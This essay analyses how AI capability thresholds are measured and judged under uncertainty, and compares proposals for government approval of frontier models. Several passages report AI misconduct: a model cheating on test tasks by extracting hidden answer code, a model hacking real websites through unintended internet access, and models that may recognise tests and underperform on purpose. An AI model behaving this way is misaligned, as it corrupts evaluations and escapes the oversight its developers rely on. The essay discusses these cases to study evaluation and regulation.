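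A drug company can read the FDA's rules before it applies, expects a decision by a known date and gets a written explanation if the agency refuses. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. In its statement, the company supported giving the government power to block dangerous models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Officials could also reply that a formal process would have been too slow, since a jailbreak can spread within hours. That explains why Lutnick might act before publishing his reasons, but not why he would leave them unpublished after the danger had passed.

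Secrecy also makes it harder for the industry to ask for clearer rules. PYMNTS reported that companies wanted them but were wary of pressing the White House in case it responded with export controls. An adviser who works with the major developers said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

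## Whether crossing a capability line is a measurement or a judgement

Even if the US government published its hacking threshold and all its test results, officials would still have to decide what to do about a model that scored just below the threshold. A laboratory can measure the score and estimate its margin of error, but whether to treat the model as dangerous also depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, which testing the model cannot determine.

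### The parts of a capability determination

Before a company can say whether its model could help a novice break into a hospital's computer network, someone has to settle six things.

| Part | Example | Can a laboratory settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The ability | Helping a novice break into a hospital's network | No, because someone has to choose which harms matter |
| The tasks | 100 hacking exercises | Partly, by checking how well they predict success in real attacks |
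| The effort | How many attempts, what tools and how much computing power the model gets | It can measure the score at each level, but not choose which attacker to plan for |
| The score | 52 solved, with an uncertainty of about 5 | Mostly |
| The line | 60 solved | No, because it depends on how much danger is acceptable |
| The rule for doubtful cases | Treat the line as crossed unless the tests rule it out | No, because it depends on the cost of each kind of mistake |

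Whether a model crosses a capability line can depend on the choice of tasks. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model it called Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the disclosure, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a composite index of benchmarks, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Judged by the index, Model 2 was a minor upgrade, but it would have been the company's first model to cross a line set at 60% on the research test.

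The result also depends on the testers' effort, because a model usually solves more tasks if they give it more attempts or better tools. A laboratory can report the score at each level of effort, but someone has to decide whether to plan for an attacker with the resources of a teenager or of a foreign intelligence service.

Even the score can require a judgement. In June 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than it had with any public model in the same test setup (METR 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR warned that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

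How testers score cheating can decide whether a model crosses a capability line. Suppose a model solves 52 of 100 tasks honestly and ten more by cheating. If the testers count the ten as failures, the score is 52%. If they drop them, it is 52 out of 90, or 58%. If they count them as successes, reasoning that a real attacker would also exploit bugs, it is 62%, which is over a line set at 60%.

### Decision rules and guard bands

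*Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2012), the international guide known as JCGM 106, covers how to turn an uncertain measurement into a pass or a fail. The OIML is an intergovernmental organisation that harmonises measurement rules. The guide divides a test into three operations: measuring the property, comparing the result with the requirement, and deciding what to do. It defines a decision rule as a documented rule for how to allow for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting an item.

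One of the guide's examples is a limit of 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of industrial waste water. Suppose a laboratory's standard uncertainty is 0.5 nanograms per litre. A regulator who mainly wants to protect the river can accept the water only if the measured level is 9.2 or less. With normally distributed errors and no other information about the water, a reading of 9.2 means there is about a 95% chance that the true level is within the limit. The gap of 0.8 between the limit and the highest acceptable reading is called a guard band, and it is 1.645 times the standard uncertainty.

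A regulator who mainly wants to avoid punishing innocent factories can put the guard band on the other side and reject only water that measures above 10.8. A reading of 10 fails under the strict rule and passes under the lenient one, although nobody disputes the measurement.

For a long time, European rules on drug residues in livestock were lenient. A laboratory could report a violation only if the chance of a false accusation was within a limit that lawmakers had to choose, which was 1% for growth hormones and banned substances and 5% for the rest.

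A laboratory can also use what engineers call simple acceptance, which means comparing the reading with the limit and ignoring the uncertainty. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, explains that this cannot be a valid decision rule on its own. Otherwise, a laboratory with a crude instrument could pass an item on the same reading as a laboratory with an excellent one, at a much higher risk of being wrong.

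JCGM 106 shows laboratories how to calculate the chance of each kind of mistake. It calls choices of limits "business or policy decisions" and leaves them to others.

### A model that solves 52 of 100 tasks

The same reasoning applies to an AI model that solves 52 of 100 tasks when the line is 60%. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind that matters, the standard error is:

√(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

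The one-sided 95% upper bound is 52 + 1.645 × 5, or about 60.2%, and the corresponding lower bound is about 43.8%. The tests therefore narrowly fail to rule out a true success rate of 60%, but they are far from establishing that the rate is that high.

| Decision rule | Result for a score of 52 | Lowest score that counts as crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed unless ruled out | Crossed | 52 |
| Score compared directly with the line | Not crossed | 60 |
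| Not crossed unless shown | Not crossed | 68 |

For any score from 52 to 67, the cautious and lenient rules give opposite answers. A company that announces a line of 60% without a decision rule can therefore decide either way whether a score in that range crosses it. The director of the National Security Agency must also choose a rule for the government's hacking threshold, and may do so in secret.

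More tasks would narrow the disputed range. If the model solved 520 of 1,000, the upper bound would be about 54.6%, and the model would not have crossed the line under any of the three rules. But if all the exercises come from student competitions and real hospital networks are different, a longer test will only measure more precisely how well the model does on competition exercises, not how well it would do on hospital networks.

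The conditions in JCGM 106 are hard for AI tests to meet. It covers items with a single measurable property that has an essentially unique true value, and it assumes that the laboratory has corrected for every significant systematic error it recognises. A steel block has one length, to a good approximation, but a model's success rate depends on how testers phrase the task and how long they let the model run. A guard band calculated from the number of tasks covers only the random error from sampling the tasks.

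A decision-maker can also consider how bad each mistake would be. If nothing else is known about the model, a score of 52 leaves roughly a 5.5% chance that the true rate is 60% or more. Restricting the model then does less expected harm if missing a dangerous model would be more than about 17 times as bad as restricting a safe one (0.945 ÷ 0.055 ≈ 17). Most people would accept that ratio for help with a biological weapon that could kill thousands, but might not for help with defacing websites. A statistician can calculate the 5.5% but has no special authority on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

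### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this risk forces scientists to make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People would reasonably want much stronger evidence for the claim about the drug.

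The FDA's acceptance of more uncertainty for some severe diseases fits Rudner's argument. So does the mercury limit, where the strict and lenient regulators differ over which mistake is worse, even though they agree about what is in the water.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, but should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. One finding may inform many decisions, and the consequences of being wrong differ between them. A doctor about to vaccinate children needs more confidence that the vaccine is free of live virus than a vet does, so no single level of proof is right for both. On Jeffrey's view, AI testers would report a 5.5% chance that the model is over the line and leave the decision about how to respond to others.

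Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has also accepted a hypothesis, for example that the probability is 5.5% and not 10%. Jeffrey's supporters can answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a further claim about that confidence. That may be true of a person's own beliefs, but a published figure comes from a calculation, and somebody had to decide that the calculation was good enough to publish.

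From 2000 onwards, Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument by looking at what scientists do before they calculate any probability. One of her examples was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Three sets of pathologists examined slides of the same rats' livers between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous, while one who counts none of them may miss a real danger. That choice affects any probability a statistician later calculates from the count.

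The ten tasks that the imaginary model solved by cheating are much like Douglas's borderline slides. A report that gave only the final probability would not show whether the testers had counted those tasks.

Douglas distinguished between using values to decide how much evidence to demand, which she thought legitimate, and using them as evidence, which she did not. A company may reasonably demand strong proof before it restricts a useful model, but it may not conclude that the model is weak because a restriction would be expensive. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these a company has done unless it set its standard of proof before seeing the results.

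Jeffrey's position is still useful as advice. Testers can report a range and say which choices affect it most, so that other people can apply their own standard of proof. But his division of labour requires the people who decide to be separate from the people who test, and in an AI company the same executives may approve both the estimate and the release.

### Questions that science can ask but not answer

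In 1972, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described a different limit. He used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that are about facts and use scientific language, but that science cannot answer in practice. For example, he calculated that detecting the genetic effects of a very small dose of radiation directly would require an experiment on about 8 billion mice.

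Nobody can directly measure whether an AI model raises the chance of a biological attack. Such attacks are very rare, and it would be unethical to give novices a model and a dangerous pathogen to see how many succeed. Companies use substitute tasks, such as writing plans or doing laboratory work with harmless organisms. These can show that a model gives useful advice, but experts have to judge how much that advice would help an attacker.

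Weinberg thought that scientists should make clear where the science ends. Testing whether a model can find bugs in a browser is ordinary science, because testers can run the attack and see whether it works. Estimating the damage criminals would do with that ability is what he called trans-scientific, meaning that the question can be put to science but science can't answer it. A capability line defined by working attacks is therefore easier to measure than one defined by "severe harm", though someone still has to estimate the harm when choosing the line.

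### Precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and with filters to block help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The company said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its line for these safeguards, as it could with every earlier model. It had not concluded that the model had crossed the line, but it followed the rule that a line counts as crossed unless this is ruled out.

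Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people with little expertise had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Opus 4 system card, a technical report released with the model, participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Based on its own analysis, Anthropic had estimated that a factor of 5 would mean significant extra risk and that anything up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable.

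Opus 4 passed on a direct comparison, because its factor was below 2.8. But the groups were small, and each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If the internet group's true average had been 20%, for example, the same Opus 4 result would have given a factor of 3.15, which is over the limit. Anthropic in effect applied a guard band, treating a result near the limit as if it had crossed it, though it had not published the band's width in advance. The decision also had a drawback, because filters for dangerous biology sometimes block legitimate researchers.

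OpenAI took a similar approach to biology with GPT-5. A year later, its reasoning about GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability was closer to "not crossed unless shown", because it relied on the model's failure to produce a complete attack. A company might defend different rules for different lines by pointing to how serious each mistake would be, but outsiders can judge that defence only if the company states the rules.

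### Anthropic's line for automated research

Anthropic also has a capability line for models that speed up AI research, because a company whose models help build their successors may advance faster than anyone can check the results. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from this kind of automation to be very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model.

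METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and agreed with the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field. Anthropic's survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

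In August Anthropic published a report with a revised line. According to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, the company thinks self-improving AI may start to become a problem at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic said this had not happened yet, but that it was less confident of this than before.

A factor of two looks like a line that a laboratory could check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case close to that line. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said it was "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

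METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the capability line. Anthropic and METR had similar numbers but disagreed about how to describe a result that close to the line. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

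METR also made its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. Brinsa reports that most of the team put the pace on well-specified tasks at about twice that of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In the main analysis, a composite benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If the line were set at twice the earlier pace, these results would put Anthropic over it under a rule of "crossed unless ruled out", but not under "not crossed unless shown".

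Douglas's point applies here, because the choice of statistical model moves the estimate as much as the measurement error does. METR also had to decide how much of the speed-up came from AI rather than hiring and other causes. Its subjective estimate was roughly 80% by October. If the overall pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, which is again below the line.

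The choice of what to measure matters even more. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls also measured how fast staff work, which differs from how fast research progresses, because a researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait weeks for the computers to run them.

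Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about the risk. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

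### METR's review of the misalignment rating

The August report also rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer would find clearly objectionable. Anthropic raised this rating from "very low" to "low", although no test result had crossed a line. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In the summary that Mowshowitz discusses, Anthropic reasoned that its individual claims pointed to a very low risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of its own argument.

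In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of this section. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

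The reason for the rating matters as much as the rating. If the risk is low because models lack the ability to do serious harm, it will rise as they improve, even if nothing else changes. If it were low because of reliable monitoring, the next model might be safe too. Examples withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz also doubts the monitoring. He points out that in one set of evaluations Anthropic's AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites, and that the company discovered this only in a later review.

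METR's review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR kept all its conclusions. METR has no power over a release, and it does not always address the company's capability lines. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and looked at whether the model would dramatically speed up research at the company. METR stated that this work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold, so Anthropic still had to judge for itself which side of its lines the model was on.

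### The case for fixed numbers

Companies could avoid many of these arguments by fixing a test, a threshold and a decision rule before they train the model. Somebody would still have to judge how much danger is acceptable, but they would do so before knowing which product would benefit. Staff with a release due next week would have less room to explain away a bad result. Outsiders could run the same test, and two companies with the same score would get the same decision. The National Research Council wanted common guidelines for cancer assessments for much the same reason.

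Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour their capability lines even when they think a particular crossing is harmless, because that is the purpose of a commitment. But he expects a company to change the line if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model that seems dangerous as having crossed the line even if it hasn't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains updated lines for both automated research and new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz accepts that rules sometimes have to be loosened, since nobody would adopt a strict rule that could never change, but he wants a much higher bar for changing one when a decision is pending.

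The practical objection to fixed numbers is that tests stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tracked the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. On METR's mostly software tasks, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. Strong and weak models that scored differently on a test last year may now all get nearly full marks on it. The company then has to write a harder test, and a score of 60% on the new test does not indicate the same level of capability as 60% on the old one.

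Models may also notice that they are being tested. METR (2026) said its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was that such awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that recognised a capability test could do badly on purpose. If it could solve 62% of the tasks but deliberately failed a tenth of the total, it could score 52%. Giving it 1,000 tasks instead of 100 would narrow the guard band without correcting the score.

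These objections are strong reasons not to trust one test for years, but they give less support to deciding each case afresh, because an executive relying on judgement will mostly see the same worn-out tests and the same evasive model. A company can fix in advance the score at which it will retire a test. It can also widen the guard band to allow for errors that more tasks won't reduce, though experts will have to guess how wide to make it.

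If Anthropic had committed beforehand to treating its line of two as "crossed unless ruled out", an estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin would have counted as a crossing, and nobody would have had to choose between "roughly two" and "less than two".

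## Proposals for an AI approval agency and the objections

No American law requires Anthropic to get an agency's permission before releasing a model, so it can choose its own rule for a doubtful result like 1.97. In 2026 a senior White House official, several think tanks and Anthropic's chief executive proposed stronger government checks. They disagreed about who should do the checking and what should happen when the evidence is unclear.

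### "Just like an FDA drug"

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an executive order on new AI models. He wanted them "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) suggested that CAISI might review the models.

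Less than four weeks later, President Trump signed the June order, which expressly creates no mandatory licence. Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, ruled out formal licensing again in July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The administration still kept the idea of showing new models to the National Security Agency (NSA) early. Tech Policy Press argues that early access is no substitute for a safety review, because it lets the NSA, but not the public, learn what a model can do.

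### A certificate modelled on aircraft

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full approval scheme based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of aircraft. The scheme would cover any model that a company plans to train with more than a set amount of computing power.

The regulator would first have to authorise the training. The company would describe the model, estimate how its abilities will grow and show that its security measures are in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for that model, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. For example, the regulator might require that the model give novices no significant help with a dangerous virus, and the company might propose a trial comparing novices with and without the model. If the finished model met every requirement, the regulator would issue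 a card stating the conditions for its release and the safety measures the company must maintain.

The scheme starts before training because a company can use a dangerous model internally, or lose it to thieves, without ever releasing it.

*Certified Safe* supports its choice of the FAA by citing American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That count leaves out foreign airlines, so it excludes the 346 people who died on an Indonesian and an Ethiopian Boeing 737 MAX, a plane the FAA had certified.

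The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing chose, paid and supervised the people who checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. The plane had a new system that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the system about four times as powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. Faulty readings activated it on the two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. A House committee published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure while working on the FAA's behalf. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the system.

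The FAA had full legal power to refuse the 737 MAX but did not know enough to use it. An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position, since the people who best understand a new model work for its developer. After the crashes, Congress still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, but it required the FAA to approve each of those employees and made it an offence for their managers to interfere. The FAA's power did matter once the danger was clear, because the agency used it to ground the plane for 20 months.

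### Anthropic's version

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) also bases his proposal on the FAA. He wants the government to require testing and auditing of frontier models, and to block or reverse the release of any that do not meet high safety standards. He published the essay on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department ordered his company to restrict Fable 5.

Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with the essay. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. An outside evaluator would then see each company's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. To stop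 companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, much as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

The framework gives lawmakers several options for enforcement, and the one it describes most fully is weaker than aircraft certification. An agency could act if a company failed to publish its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Under one optional safeguard, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk.

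In its October review, for example, METR doubted Anthropic's evidence on misalignment but agreed that the risk was low. An agency bound by that safeguard could not use METR's doubts as grounds for blocking the models. By contrast, an FAA engineer with similar doubts about a wing could refuse to certify the aircraft.

OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release.

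In November, Amodei (2026) added to his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for evaluators who work inside the companies and for legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

### CAISI, private verifiers and the bills in Congress

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls for a mandatory review of every frontier model. Models that fail could not be released. Sexton suggests that either Congress could assign the reviews to CAISI, which already tests models and could use classified information, or the government could license private companies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers' safety claims.

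Under either plan, Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI a legal mandate and at least $100 million a year, roughly seven to ten times the published estimates of its current budget. A law could also require CAISI to publish its findings, which would make it harder for officials to silence the centre, as they reportedly did in June.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, which would use private verifiers. According to Sexton, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But neither this bill nor the pair's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, requires anyone to approve a model before release.

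The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) also proposes using private verifiers, but wants minimum federal standards for companies' safety frameworks set first. Companies could choose their own verifiers for routine checks, and the government would assign further audits.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a smaller change, which is to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. According to the paper, the June order lets the NSA director both set the hacking threshold and decide which models have crossed it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Under the proposal, the agencies would still make the final decision, and companies would still take part voluntarily. The centres take no money from AI developers, but many depend on the Defense Department, which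 includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

| Proposal | Setting the line | Producing the evidence | Judging the evidence | Acting on the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-style certificate | Regulator, for each model | Developer, through agreed experiments | Regulator | No release without the regulator's approval |
| Anthropic's framework | Developer, within risk categories set by law | Developer and outside evaluator | Developer and evaluator | Developer releases; an agency or court can step in |
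| Mandatory review by CAISI | CAISI | Developer and CAISI | CAISI | No release if the model fails |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress, for emergencies | Developer and licensed verifier | Verifier | Developer releases; Commerce Secretary can suspend |
| Research centres as assessors | NSA director | Research centres | Research centres, then federal agencies | Developer, at least officially |

None of these proposals is law. Federal legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders support a bill, but Trump may oppose it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in the states, the strictest bills have failed while laws close to existing industry practice have passed.

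### Nine auditing regimes compared

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied how other industries divide auditing between governments and private auditors. They picked nine regimes from critical sectors with fast innovation, covering aircraft, radio devices, medical software, large online platforms, company accounts, financial products, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each regime, they asked who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

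They then scored the industries on features that might explain the differences, using some rough measures. For example, they judged how uncertain an industry's risks were partly by the length of its international technical standards, and the public importance of those risks by the number of Google News results.

Public bodies did more of the work where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, where claims were expensive to check and where the information was sensitive. In aviation, the government was heavily involved at all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the security evidence, and the government only supervised the auditors.

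Frontier AI scores high on all four features, so Stein and colleagues recommend that governments run the most safety-critical tests themselves, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could check companies' management and security and run tests that need only ordinary access. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, many more than the European Commission's evaluation unit has.

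Stein and colleagues assumed that a regime works well when its auditors suit its industry, and did not measure whether any of the nine regimes prevents harm. Their comparison is therefore stronger evidence of how governments usually handle dangerous and secretive industries than of how they should. Aviation, the industry that produced the 737 MAX, had some of the heaviest public involvement they found.

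### Politics, competition and free speech

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that an approval agency would punish companies the government dislikes. Its main example is the Fable 5 order, which officials issued without an approval agency. Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but it calls the present arrangement "somehow worse than a formal licensing process" and concedes that an established process offers predictable rules, public reasons and oversight by Congress.

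Most of this objection is therefore about unwritten discretion, which Congress could limit by requiring published criteria, equal treatment and quick appeals to a court. Some of it applies to any approval agency, because people always have reason to seek control of a power to refuse approval. A statute also gives only partial protection, as the 2025 dismissal of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission member showed. Unless Congress also narrowed the export control laws, a president could use them to bypass the new agency.

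Others suspect that large companies want strict rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's essay would revive this accusation. The economic reasoning is sound, because the same review would cost a smaller company a larger share of its revenue. A $20 million review would cost 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.04% for one earning $50 billion.

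Anthropic's thresholds partly address this objection by exempting small companies, and lower user fees could help companies just above the thresholds. But an exemption based on revenue and spending would also cover a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Lawmakers can design the scheme to reduce the advantage to incumbents, though only by leaving some risk uncovered.

The First Amendment could be a harder limit, because American courts are more suspicious of licensing speech in advance than of punishing it afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship procedure because it did not guarantee a quick court decision. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled against export licences for encryption code in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion. The Ninth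 Circuit later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules.

Nobody knows whether courts would treat a trained model as speech. An agency that tested only for abilities such as hacking, with a short deadline and a right of appeal, would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that could refuse a model for any reason. But if judges decided that publishing a model's weights was fully protected speech, even a careful scheme might fail for open models.

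### Speed and later changes

In *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order*, David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance praised Trump for rejecting prior approval, which he said would have impeded AI as surely as the FDA impedes new medicines. Amodei himself says a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the system.

Most of that time goes on trials in patients, which AI models do not need. Still, even a short review is a significant delay in a field that moves this fast. At the pace METR has measured, the length of task that models can complete grows by about a fifth during a 30-day review, and almost sevenfold during the FDA's standard ten months. A firm deadline and enough staff would deal with most of this objection, though reviewers may rush to meet the deadline, as some FDA reviewers appear to have done. The wait can also be useful. Sexton's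 plan, like the June order, would use it to give early access to the companies that run critical infrastructure.

Approval also depends on the product staying the same, but developers update AI models often. The 737 MAX also illustrates this problem, because the FAA approved it as a modification of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967.

Anthropic's framework would require new documentation when a model is "materially more capable" than any the company has already deployed. If a five-point gain on a test counted as material, a company could release ten updates that each gained four points and end up 40 points higher without triggering the rule. Comparing each update with the last version that went through a full review would close this gap. The framework also requires a risk report every six months, which would eventually reveal the accumulated gain, but at METR's rate the length of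 tasks models can complete would triple between reports. Frequent updates therefore favor checks that continue after release, as in *Certified Safe*, over a single certificate.

### Open weights

The Commerce Department could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers the company controlled. If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, which makes approval before release more useful for American open-weight models.

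An American agency cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China, and Americans will find ways to download them. If the eight-month lag that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek persisted, blocking an American model would keep its abilities from becoming widely available for about that long.

No redesign of an American agency would change this, so the objection applies to any national approval scheme. It makes the benefit of approval smaller but does not eliminate it. Eight months is long enough to fix a lot of software, but not to build disease surveillance or stockpiles of medical supplies, which Anthropic's framework says take years. Anthropic therefore recommends starting on those defences now, whatever happens with approval.

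### No agreed test of safety

Cato objects that nobody knows what would make a frontier model safe enough to release. *Certified Safe* largely agrees. Two of the five main challenges it lists are writing a complete set of requirements and finding experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them.

Supporters of approval can reply that regulators often get the power first and work out the tests later. Congress told the FDA in 1962 to demand well-controlled studies of whether drugs worked, and the agency did not define them in detail until 1970. Companies also have more reason to invest in good tests when they need them to sell their products. But FDA reviewers could eventually see whether patients recovered, while an AI regulator may have no such evidence about a rare catastrophe until one happens.

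Approval also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Under an emergency power such as the FRONTIER Act's, a developer can release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, whereas Hassett's standard would require the developer to prove that it is safe. METR's October review suggests that Anthropic could not have proved this for its models, even though METR thought the risk was low. A regulator would then have had to refuse the models or apply some standard other than literal proof of safety.

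This objection is serious for any general certificate of safety but weaker for a narrow one. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a computer system, so an agency could set limits on hacking ability, or on how easily users can get around the safeguards, and refuse to approve models that exceed them. It could not yet set such a limit for the risk that a model will deceive its developer, because a model that recognises the test may behave well until the test is over.
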